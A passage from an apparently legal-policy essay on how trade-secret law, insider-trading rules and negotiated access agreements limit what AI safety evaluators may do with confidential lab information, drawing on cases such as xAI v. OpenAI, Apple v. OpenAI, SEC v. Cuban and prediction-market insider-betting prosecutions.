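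Failed experiments are an even harder case. Lawyers call the knowledge gained from them negative know-how, and it can be a trade secret under the official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws. The commentary gives the example of costly research proving that a process will not work. The federal Act doesn't mention failures, but proof that a method fails can easily have economic value for a competitor who would otherwise try it.

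Enforcing that protection strictly would face the problem Megarry had with his aluminium component, because a researcher cannot unlearn that a method fails. A court can more easily stop her from handing over a list of failed experiments, or from telling colleagues to cancel a project because of what Lab A found. If she just never suggests the method, it would be hard to say what she did wrong, and harder to prove it.

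Some companies avoid these arguments with a residuals clause, which is common in confidentiality agreements drafted by large technology companies. It lets the recipient use whatever people who had proper access to the information remember unaided. A typical clause excludes anything someone memorised on purpose and gives no rights under patents or copyrights. Because the Act forbids only use without consent, the clause works as consent in advance.

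A residuals clause suits companies whose engineers see many partners' plans and cannot keep track of where each idea came from. A forecasting group might want one for the same reason. But the clause lets people use whatever they remember, regardless of how much harm that use would do. The evaluator would easily remember Lab A's score, which is a single number, and the fact that a method failed. She could then use both at Lab B, while a long configuration file, which nobody could remember, would stay protected. Lab A would give away the two secrets that the law would otherwise protect most clearly. It would give up much less by letting her use her skill at building tasks, since she could use most of that skill anyway.

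### When the new job itself is the threat

If people can't help using what they know, a court might protect a secret by barring someone who knows it from certain jobs. American lawyers call this the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, and its best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995).

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its confidential plans for the coming year, including pricing and distribution. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's All Sport. PepsiCo had no proof that he had taken documents or told Quaker anything. The federal appeals court in Chicago nonetheless upheld an order that kept him out of the job until May 1995. The judges thought he would rely on PepsiCo's plans whenever he made decisions for Quaker, unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". They also gave weight to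 his lack of candour with PepsiCo about the move.

Redmond closely resembles an evaluator who goes to Lab B knowing Lab A's current plans. The order in his case was short and ended at about the time the plans would have lost much of their value. It also concerned particular plans, since PepsiCo did not claim to own Redmond's general ability to sell soft drinks.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine entirely. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* explains that a California court rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a covenant not to compete. Under California law, a company must show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used its secret, not just that a new job makes future use likely.

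Congress took a middle course in 2016. Under section 1836, a court may act against threatened misappropriation, but it may not prevent a person from taking a job or override state laws that protect the freedom to work. Any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of a threat, "not merely on the information the person knows". So if Lab A and Lab B are both in California, as several leading AI companies are, Lab A has almost no chance of getting a court to stop the evaluator's move. If Lab A wants her to wait, it needs her agreement before she enters the building, and probably a lawyer's advice on whether that agreement would hold.

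### xAI's failed suit against OpenAI

Two recent lawsuits against OpenAI show how the rules work when AI companies compete for staff. In the first, Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of taking its secrets by hiring its engineers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI".

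The amended complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's model Grok 4. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in that area, recruited him for that reason, and asked him to give a presentation about a past project. According to xAI, his slides had the words "confidential material" on the first page and described xAI's training recipes, which ones had worked best, and what problems had come up.

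Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend, in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin found that they would not, for several reasons.

Asking a candidate about earlier work is routine in hiring, and xAI had alleged nothing to suggest that OpenAI asked Li for secrets. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing secrets. Lin could not tell how much detail Li had given. Li might have used the slides only as notes, and the word "confidential" might have referred to his promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. Even if the engineers understood that the material was confidential to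 xAI, they might have thought it was sensitive company information but not a trade secret.

Lin then held that the claim would fail even if OpenAI had known. She read the Act to mean that a company "acquires" a secret only through active conduct, not by passively receiving or merely possessing it, and xAI had alleged only that OpenAI listened. xAI could still have won by showing that OpenAI had used or disclosed the information, but it had alleged neither. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that follows these cases, points out that the court therefore never reached the question of how xAI could have proved use.

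In her ruling, Lin did not find that Li had kept xAI's secrets confidential, or that his slides contained none of them. The Star's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI has also sued Li, and in separate litigation he has invoked his constitutional right not to answer when asked whether he shared any. Other judges do not have to follow Lin's view of passive receipt, although she could cite earlier California decisions for it. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have brought the claim.

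The ruling puts most of the risk on the safety researcher who changes jobs. Lab B may ask the evaluator to talk about her past work. If she volunteers Lab A's failed method, she has probably misappropriated a secret by disclosing it, but under Lin's reasoning Lab B has not broken the law by listening. Lab B becomes liable if it uses the information when it knows, or should know, that she had no right to share it. A careful employer would therefore tell her before the interview what not to say, and many would do so in their own interest.

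### Apple's suit and OpenAI's reply

In its complaint of 10 July 2026, Apple (2026) accuses OpenAI, its hardware affiliate io Products and two former Apple employees of stealing secrets about consumer devices. The case shows how differently the law treats copied files and a worker's experience, though it is not about AI models.

Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026, kept an Apple laptop and exploited a software bug to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's hardware chief, asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to their interviews. Apple also says that OpenAI misled an Apple supplier into carrying out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI. If Apple can prove these claims, OpenAI did much more than passively receive information.

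OpenAI and both men deny wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages that the company says show Liu's former colleagues asking him for help finding files for their Apple work. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that the two sides' forensic experts disagree about whether Liu used a file of Apple's secrets in March.

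Some of Apple's claims cover more than files and parts. The complaint accuses Liu of "deploying Apple's institutional knowledge" in his work for OpenAI, which could describe nearly anything an engineer learns in eight years at a company. Apple also says that if an item turns out not to be a trade secret, the agreement its employees sign still protects it. OpenAI can cite *Hooked Media* against Apple, which won that case as a defendant by relying on workers' freedom to use their own knowledge. Another Mondaq article predicts that OpenAI will argue that some of the supposed secrets are only its employees' general expertise.

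In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had not identified the specific secrets at issue (iClarified, *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice*, 2026). According to Cult of Mac, Apple answered that a detailed public filing would reveal the secrets it wants to protect, and that a 2025 federal appeals ruling allows it to wait. Both sides have a point, since a defendant cannot tell a secret from a skill until somebody names the secret, but a company that names it too early may destroy it. James Gale, a lawyer quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Apple v OpenAI* (2026), suspects that Apple sued only under federal trade-secret law to avoid California's stricter demand for detail.

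Judge Edward Davila has mostly pressed Apple to be specific. In an October order he gave Apple early access to interview guides and presentations that might mention its technology, but not yet to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) says he put off Apple's requests about "Apple Originated Information" because he found the category too amorphous. TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini* reports that about two weeks later he allowed some of the requests, after the two sides had narrowed them.

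At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The agreement was voluntary, though the judge can enforce it, and OpenAI did not admit to having used anything. But Apple has since described the agreement as an order to stop using its information.

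Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It alleged that a worker who had left Apple for OpenAI, and later went back, had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for these claims. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* reports that OpenAI repeated the accusation in formal counterclaims on 27 November.

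OpenAI's counterclaims also challenge Apple's employment agreements, which OpenAI says cover practically everything non-public that employees learn, even if it isn't a trade secret, and so restrict professional skills. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* quotes OpenAI's complaint that Apple can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Neither company has proved its allegations, and the court has not decided how far Apple's agreements can extend beyond its trade secrets. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

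In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made the usual distinction between hiring a competitor's employees and using its secrets. He said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI has a problem if those employees took confidential documents and the company is using them.

### What the evaluator may take with her

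Suppose the evaluator visited Lab A under terms that required secrecy and let her use the information only for the safety assessment. The American rules would treat her three pieces of knowledge roughly as follows.

| Question | (a) The unreleased score | (b) The failed method | (c) Skill at building hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it secret? | Yes, until Lab A publishes it | Yes, unless rivals already know | Mostly not, since people across the field have it |
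| Does its value come from secrecy? | Yes, for a short time | Yes, perhaps for years | No, it is valuable because it takes long practice |
| Can Lab A name it? | Easily | Yes, if it can describe what it tried | Only particular techniques |
| Is it a trade secret? | Very probably | Probably | No, apart from those techniques |

Training methods are a safe example of a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that a leading model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the methods behind them "comfortably satisfy" the statutory test. The firm is less sure about the outputs of a model that anyone can use over the internet. A score on an unreleased model raises less doubt, because the public cannot test the model.

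If she joins Lab B, her legal duties about the score and the failed method would be much like those under the narrow professional duty. But to enforce the legal duties, Lab A would need evidence that she had acted on what she knew, and would have to go to court at great expense.

The bet on the release date fits trade-secret law less well. She would be using the score for a purpose Lab A never agreed to, which falls within the wording of the Act. But trade-secret suits are normally about competing products, and Lab A might lose nothing from her bet. It could perhaps claim her winnings, but few companies would risk exposing a valuable secret in a lawsuit to recover a few thousand dollars. The person who lost the bet has no claim, because he does not own the secret.

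Trade-secret law differs most clearly from the view of Mechanize's critics in the case of the company that sells training tasks. The evaluator's skill came partly from Lab A's engineers, and she would earn a great deal from it, but neither fact makes it Lab A's property. If an engineer showed her an unpublished way to stop models from cheating a grader, Lab A could describe that technique to a judge and ask for an order against its use. It could not do the same for her sense of which tasks will prove hard, because she built that up over years of tests, most of them on other companies' models, and a judge could only stop her from using it by banning her from the trade.

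Mechanize's founders were in a similar position, as far as outsiders can tell. To sue them, Epoch or an AI company would have had to name a secret that they had used, and Epoch's published research could not be one. The most obviously valuable thing they took to the new company was their experience in measuring AI models, which is the kind of experience that *Hooked Media* and Article 1(3) leave workers free to use. Supporters of the trade-secret approach think this is the right result, because a worker who could not use her experience elsewhere would be tied to her first employer. Trade-secret law does not address Leong's complaint about speeding up AI, because it protects a company's investment in its secrets whether they make AI safer or more powerful.

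## The case for banning particular ways of profiting

Lab A could hardly use trade-secret law against the evaluator's bet, because the lab might lose nothing when she wins. Insider-trading law deals with this kind of conduct directly by banning people from trading on certain information, while leaving them free to do almost anything else with it.

The argument for copying it is mostly practical. Lab A and the evaluator could argue for years about whether she used its failed method at Lab B, but a broker's records show whether she bought shares on a given day. A trading ban also places little burden on her, since she can invest her savings elsewhere and keep her career. Leong complained about people profiting from what they learn, and a ban would stop the quickest way of doing that.

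### Who owes a duty to whom

No American statute expressly bans insider trading, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Cuban* (2009). The ban grew out of section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. Judges therefore had to decide whom a trader deceives by keeping quiet. Higginbotham (2010), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Mark Cuban*, summarises the three cases in which the Supreme Court answered this question.

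Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that prepared takeover documents. He deduced which companies were about to receive bids and bought their shares. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he had no relationship with the shareholders who sold to him. Under the classical theory of insider trading, corporate insiders, whom shareholders are entitled to trust, must disclose material non-public information to those shareholders or refrain from trading (information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important).

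Accountants, lawyers and consultants become temporary insiders when a company gives them confidential information solely for the company's purposes. An embedded evaluator at a listed AI company might be one too, although she could argue that she was there for the public's purposes, not the company's.

*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) extended the duty to some people who receive tips. A former officer of an insurance group told Raymond Dirks, a financial analyst, that the group was a fraud. Dirks investigated and told his clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Supreme Court held that someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider broke that duty by disclosing the information and the recipient knew or should have known it. An insider breaks the duty only by disclosing for a personal benefit. Dirks's source had wanted to expose the fraud, so the Court cleared Dirks.

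The rule has an odd result for safety work, because whether someone may trade on a disclosure can depend on why it was made. Suppose an employee tells a forecaster about a dangerous flaw in a model because she is worried about it, and he has not promised her or the company to keep it confidential or not to trade on it. She gains nothing personally, so under *Dirks* he could probably sell the company's shares legally before the news came out. If she had told him as a favour because he was a friend who trades, he could not.

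In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), O'Hagan's law firm represented a company planning a takeover, and he traded in the target's securities. He was an outsider who owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but the Supreme Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by pretending to be loyal while using their plan for himself. This reasoning, known as the misappropriation theory, is the one that fits outside evaluators best.

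| Theory | Who may not trade | To whom the duty runs | A case from safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Insiders, including temporary ones | Shareholders of the company whose shares they trade | An embedded evaluator sells shares in the company she is visiting |
| Tipping | Someone who knowingly benefits from an insider's breach | The same shareholders | A forecaster trades on what a friend at the company gave him as a favour |
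| Misappropriation | Someone who betrays the source of the information | The source | An evaluator trades in a rival's shares on the strength of what Lab A showed her |

O'Hagan would not have violated section 10(b) if he had told his firm and its client beforehand that he planned to trade, because the wrong is deception. An evaluator who announced her bet to Lab A would be in the same position, though she might still break her contract. The European Union and Britain avoid these puzzles by prohibiting anyone who holds inside information, and knows or ought to know that it is inside information, from using it to deal, whether or not they owe anyone a duty.

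### Awareness instead of use

A trader with a clear duty may still say that she would have sold anyway, perhaps to buy a house. American appeals courts disagreed in the 1990s about how to treat that defence. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the court in New York suggested that knowingly possessing the information was enough, reasoning that information, unlike a loaded gun, cannot lie idle in a person's brain. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the court in Atlanta required the SEC to show that the trader had used the information. It allowed a strong inference of use from possession, which the trader could rebut with an innocent explanation. The same year, in *United States v. Smith*, the court in San Francisco refused to let prosecutors in a criminal case rely on any such presumption and required them to prove use, though they could do so with circumstantial evidence.

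The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to settle what it means to trade "on the basis of" information (*Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures*, a later SEC release republished by InsuranceNewsNet). Under the rule, a person does so if she was aware of the information when she bought or sold (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The SEC has to show what she knew and when, but not why she traded. Emails and meeting records may be enough to prove her knowledge.

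The test in Rule 10b5-1 avoids the difficulty that troubled Megarry in *Coco*, where the recipient of a secret had to behave as if he had never heard it. Under the rule, a person with inside information only has to avoid trading until the information is public or stale. This is a great advantage for safety work, because the rule works equally well whether or not people can set aside what they know.

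The rule allows a person to trade while aware of inside information if she committed to the trade before she learned it, for example through a written formula that fixes the amount, price and date. After that, she must give up any influence over the trades (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). Under amendments from 2022, people who aren't directors or officers must also wait 30 days before the first trade under a new trading plan.

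The other exception is for organisations. According to FindLaw's *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* (2025), an organisation can base its defence on procedures that keep the people who make investment decisions from learning the information. A bank can therefore trade in a company's shares while another department advises that company on a merger, provided an information barrier separates the traders from the advisers.

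The awareness test is not entirely settled law. When the SEC brought the "shadow trading" case described below, federal trial courts in the western United States still disagreed about whether the agency had to prove that a trader had actually used the inside information, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

### Mark Cuban's promise

Many outside testers agree to keep information confidential, but such an agreement does not clearly bar them from trading on it. The SEC spent years litigating this question with Mark Cuban, the businessman who owned the Dallas Mavericks.

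In March 2004 Cuban bought 600,000 shares, or 6.3%, of Mamma.com, a Canadian search-engine company. Later that spring the company decided to raise money by selling new shares privately at a discount, and at the end of June it decided to invite him to take part. According to the SEC's complaint, the chief executive called Cuban on 28 June and said he had confidential information, which Cuban agreed to keep confidential. Cuban was furious when he heard the plan, because it would dilute his holding, and he ended the call by saying, "Well, now I'm screwed. I can't sell."

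Later that day Cuban called the company's investment bank and spent eight minutes asking about the terms. One minute after hanging up, he told his broker to sell all his shares. Mamma.com announced the offering after the market closed on 29 June. The price fell 8.5% the next day and eventually closed 39% down. By selling early, Cuban avoided losses of more than $750,000.

The SEC relied on Rule 10b5-2, under which a person has a duty of trust or confidence whenever she "agrees to maintain information in confidence" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). On that reading, Cuban's promise of secrecy was enough to bar him from trading.

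Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case in 2009. He rejected Cuban's argument that only an existing relationship of trust, such as a lawyer's with a client, could create the duty. An agreement could also create it, but only if the person promised not to use the information as well as not to disclose it. WilmerHale's *Cuban Insider Trading Decision Will Refine Use of Confidentiality Agreements* notes that the promise not to use the information could be implicit, but Fitzwater could not find even an implicit one in the complaint. He took "I can't sell" as a sign that Cuban thought a sale would be illegal, not as evidence of a promise. He also held that the SEC had exceeded its powers by making a rule under which a promise of confidentiality alone was enough.

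The SEC appealed. *Confidentiality Agreement on Inside Information Also Includes Duty Not to Trade* (2010) summarises its brief, which argued that no company sharing information on such terms would think it had authorised the recipient to trade. Higginbotham and two other appeal judges revived the case that September, but on a narrower ground. They thought it plausible that both men understood Cuban was to get the terms of the offering only to decide whether to take part. Otherwise he would have held "an exclusive license to trade" on information he could not share with anyone else. The judges did not decide whether the SEC's rule was valid.

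Back in Fitzwater's court, Cuban argued that the SEC had to prove a valid offer and acceptance, as in a contract case. CCBJ reports that Fitzwater disagreed. The case went to trial, and in October 2013, more than nine years after the sale, a jury in Dallas found Cuban not liable.

The verdict left the legal point open, and Rule 10b5-2 is still in force. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in July 2025 that the SEC's insider-trading rules had survived the Supreme Court's decision to defer less to government agencies, as Santoni (2025) reported in *Court Says Insider Trading Rules Unscathed By Loper Bright*. The law firm O'Melveny thinks a newer case, against a man who allegedly took information from his partner's work laptop, may test Rule 10b5-2.

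Insider-trading law is therefore more complicated than people who want to borrow from it may assume. But an AI company can avoid Cuban's argument by adding a sentence to its access terms in which the tester promises not to trade or bet on what she learns. Terms that limit her to using the information for a safety assessment should have the same effect, because they contain the duty of non-use that Fitzwater required.

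### Other companies' shares, and trades nobody makes

Much of what an evaluator learns at Lab A would move the share prices of other companies, such as chip makers and software firms. Lawyers call it shadow trading when someone uses one company's secrets to trade another's shares, and the leading case is *SEC v. Panuwat*.

In 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on shares in Incyte, another drug company that investors might see as the next target. A jury found him liable for insider trading in April 2024, and the court ordered him to pay $321,197.40, which according to Freshfields was three times his profit. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading* explains that the trial judge had reasoned that the two companies were connected through a niche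 of the drug industry, so news about one was material to the other.

Three judges heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. Much of the hearing concerned Medivation's trading policy, which barred staff from using the company's information to trade in "another publicly traded company" and then listed kinds of company, including competitors. Panuwat says the list was exhaustive and that Incyte was not on it. According to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing". The firm expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. The judges have not yet ruled. If they uphold the verdict, their court will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

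The tester who sold his shares in a contract-drafting company after trying an unreleased model was shadow trading. The SEC would have a simpler case against him than against Panuwat, because the tester had agreed to use what he saw only for a safety report, while Panuwat's duty depends partly on how a judge reads the list of companies in his employer's insider trading policy. An AI company that wants to prohibit such trades should name them in its terms so that evaluators don't have to guess which firms count as connected.

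If the tester had been planning to sell shares in a chip maker, and kept them because the model impressed him, he might have gained just as much. But Rule 10b5-1 applies to a purchase or sale, and he would have made neither. *Insider Abstention* (2003), by the law professor Jesse Fried, examines this gap. European and British law closes a small part of it by treating someone who cancels an order because of inside information as an insider dealer. Someone who never placed an order may still use inside information to decide not to trade.

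The gap may be tolerable in share trading, since a regulator could hardly force people to make sales they had only considered. It is much more serious in research, because the evaluator who goes to Lab B and never proposes Lab A's failed method also profits by doing nothing, and this could be her most valuable use of the information.

### Bets on AI companies

Prediction markets let people profit from facts about AI companies that have no listed shares. METR's confidentiality policy warns staff about forecasting on public markets where they may have inside knowledge, and lists this among easy mistakes such as revealing names in calendar entries. A bet can disclose information as well as use it, because other traders may infer from a sudden price move that somebody has inside knowledge.

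At least one AI company has confirmed a case among its own staff. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, a senior executive. WIRED obtained the message, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes it. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 more positions around OpenAI events since March 2023. The company relied on signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet, which are grounds for suspicion but not proof.

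In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, alleging that he looked up Google's unpublished list of the most-searched people of 2025 and bet on the results. The alleged bets were not about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the internal tool he allegedly used had "Google Confidential" in red at the top. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* reports that he risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* reports that Google put him on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies. His lawyers have argued that the trading took place outside the United States.

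Trades leave records, which is much of the reason for preferring a narrow ban. Spagnuolo's account was anonymous, but the market published every trade. An outsider noticed that the account had been right on 22 of 23 bets and said publicly that it must belong to a Google insider, according to BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*.

A case from accounting is closer to an outside evaluator's position. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026).

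The main American rule for these markets is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which copies the language of Rule 10b-5. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that only the misappropriation theory applies, because an event has no shareholders to whom anybody could owe a duty. The CFTC must show that the trader breached a duty to the source of the information. An evaluator who had promised Lab A only to keep information confidential could therefore argue, as Cuban did, that the promise did not forbid trading on it.

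It also follows that people may trade on their own information. Former congressman George Santos allegedly bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC accused him of manipulation, alleging that he had made misleading statements about his plans, but did not accuse him of insider trading. By the same reasoning, a forecaster may bet on his own unpublished forecast, as long as he did not build it from information his sources gave him in confidence.

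Government testers face a stricter provision, which lawyers call the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the film *Trading Places*. It bars trading on non-public information misappropriated from a federal source. The government's first charge under it was against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier accused of making about $400,000 from bets on the removal of Venezuela's president.

The CFTC's authority depends on whether these bets are "swaps", a kind of financial contract. To count as a swap, a bet usually has to be on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Prediction Markets' Claim That Sports Event Contracts Are "Swaps"*, the federal appeals court for the western states held in August 2026 that sports contracts are not swaps, contradicting an April ruling from another appeals court. The release of a leading AI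 model has more obvious economic consequences than a football match, so a bet on its date probably qualifies. A bet on which model will top a public ranking is less certain to qualify.

Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes that some markets ban more than the law does. In June 2026 one of them, Kalshi, began checking where people work before they trade in sensitive markets, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. Such a check might stop Lab A's employees but miss the evaluator, who works for a separate testing group. By June 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills on insider betting, but none had passed. The rule the CFTC proposed that month concerns which event contracts a market may list, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction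 Markets* (2026).

### An awareness test for founders and researchers

The critics of Mechanize were concerned about a new company, not share trading. An awareness test for founders might bar an evaluator from starting or investing in an AI business while she knows unpublished facts from Lab A that would matter to that business. Nobody would have to prove that she used those facts. Founding a company leaves a dated record, and Lab A's access logs would show what she had seen.

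But the test works for shares because the information soon becomes public. Once a company publishes its results, the people who knew them early can trade again. Lab A might keep its failed method secret for years, and the ban on her could last as long as it did. She would also lose her livelihood if she had to stay out of AI, whereas an investor who has to avoid one company's shares can buy others. California would probably treat the rule as a promise not to compete and refuse to enforce it.

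A fixed end date, such as six months after the assessment, would make the rule fairer. But almost everyone who completes an assessment knows something that would matter to an AI business, so the awareness test would exempt hardly anybody. The rule would in effect be an ordinary cooling-off period, which the two sides could write down more simply.

The test fails altogether for research directions. A researcher decides what to try next many times a week, usually without recording the decision. A rule against working on reinforcement learning while aware of Lab A's unpublished results would bar her from a large part of the field.

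The exceptions to Rule 10b5-1 are easier to adapt. Before she enters Lab A, an evaluator could give her employer or a lawyer a dated description of the projects and companies she is already considering. If she later started one of them, she could show that the idea came first. Share-trading plans work because the trader gives up control over the trades. A founder can't give up control in that way, so the document would protect the original idea but not every later decision. It would still be worth having, since it would take only an afternoon to write and could settle a suspicion that nobody could otherwise disprove.

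Information barriers could help a large employer. Lab B, for example, could keep her out of decisions about the failed method without telling her colleagues why. A start-up with three founders cannot do this, because the person who knows the secret also makes the decisions.

### The evaluator's bet and her career

Under a ban modelled on these rules, the evaluator could not bet on the release date while she knew the unreleased score, even if she had thought before her visit that the model would be released early. She also could not buy shares in a chip maker that would benefit from Lab A's success, or use her knowledge that the failed method had delayed the model to bet against an early release.

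If she had already placed the bet when Lab A invited her, she could keep it, since she would not be trading, but she could not sell it after seeing the score. It would be sensible to tell Lab A and her employer about the bet before the visit and then leave it unchanged.

The ban would not affect her job at Lab B or her company selling training tasks. Trade-secret law would still protect the score and the failed method, and the insider-trading model adds nothing to that protection. Her skill at building tasks is not the kind of information the model covers. She would give up a bet that might earn her a few thousand dollars but keep the options that could earn her, or Lab B, millions.

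Supporters can reply that nobody needs to bet on Lab A's plans to do useful work, whereas her skills might improve Lab B's safety tests as well as its models. A rule that forbids only the bet prevents some abuse while barely restricting honest people, which is a good reason to put it in every access agreement. But it would do little to address Leong's main worry, that private knowledge would speed up AI, because such a bet would not make any model more capable.

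## The case for relying on negotiated access agreements

Mark Cuban never signed a promise not to trade, but an AI company can require one from an evaluator before giving her access. The agreement can also settle much of what the other approaches leave open, including what she may publish, how long her duties last and whether she may work for a competitor afterwards. On this view, evaluators don't need a shared ethic about using what they learn, because each can read the terms she agreed to.

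Justice Sopinka made this argument in *Lac Minerals*, pointing out that Corona could have asked for a promise but hadn't. Many labs and evaluators now start with the contract too. OpenAI said in September 2026 that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree in advance on access rights, security rules, the evaluator's independence and legal protections, and suggest templates to save drafting time.

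A company can use a contract to restrict information that is too ordinary to be a trade secret, and in a lawsuit the main question is whether somebody broke a promise. The terms can be stricter for a three-month stay inside the company than for an afternoon of testing over the internet. An evaluator who dislikes the terms can turn the job down.

### What OpenAI's testers sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside groups sign before they assess unreleased models. The excerpts seem to come from at least two standard forms, because the outside group is the "Supplier" in some passages and the "Receiving Party" in another. So a tester may have agreed to only some of these terms.

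In the supplier form, confidential information means "any information, materials or knowledge regarding OpenAI" and its business that the group receives or has access to through the work. The examples include finances, customers, programming techniques and research. An evaluator who overhears engineers discussing a failed training run must probably keep what she heard confidential, even though nobody meant to tell her. The definition also covers the group's own work product and the terms of the contract, so the group needs permission to describe its results or the conditions under which it got them.

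The confidentiality restrictions do not apply to information that becomes public through no fault of the group, that the group can show it already rightfully had, or that comes from someone else who was entitled to pass it on without restriction.

The group must keep everything else in strict confidence and may not use it "in any way, commercially or otherwise", except to perform its services for OpenAI. This is the duty of non-use that Judge Fitzwater found missing from Cuban's promise. The duty is very broad and, read literally, would bar an evaluator who learns how OpenAI tests its models for deception from using the idea to improve a safety test at another company without OpenAI's permission. Few people in AI safety would want to stop her, and OpenAI might well agree if she asked.

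A separate clause lets the group use its own work product for research, teaching and academic publication. The use must be non-commercial and must not reveal confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. Outputs of unreleased models count as confidential, as does anything the group made by using them. Under the contract, a model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the proposed publication date, so a group can often avoid this restriction by waiting for the launch. Waiting does not help if OpenAI keeps the model for internal use, and the findings on such a model may be the ones the public most needs, since no outsider can repeat the test.

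Under the receiving-party form, most duties end two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as it remains one. The duties would usually end after two years for a product plan but might never end for a failed training method. The tester has to work out for herself which information is a trade secret, and she may not get a reliable answer unless OpenAI sues her.

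The same form exempts information that the outside group developed independently, provided the group can document this and the people who did the work never had access to OpenAI's information. The group can therefore rely on the exemption for work by its other staff, but not for work by the evaluator who visited OpenAI. Megarry called a similar arrangement absurd in *Coco*, although it is less absurd for a testing group with thirty staff than for one engineer.

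The excerpts contain no residuals clause, which would have let OpenAI's testers use whatever they remembered unaided. They also contain no cooling-off period or other promise about the testers' next job, although the testers make many promises about information.

### From approval to redaction

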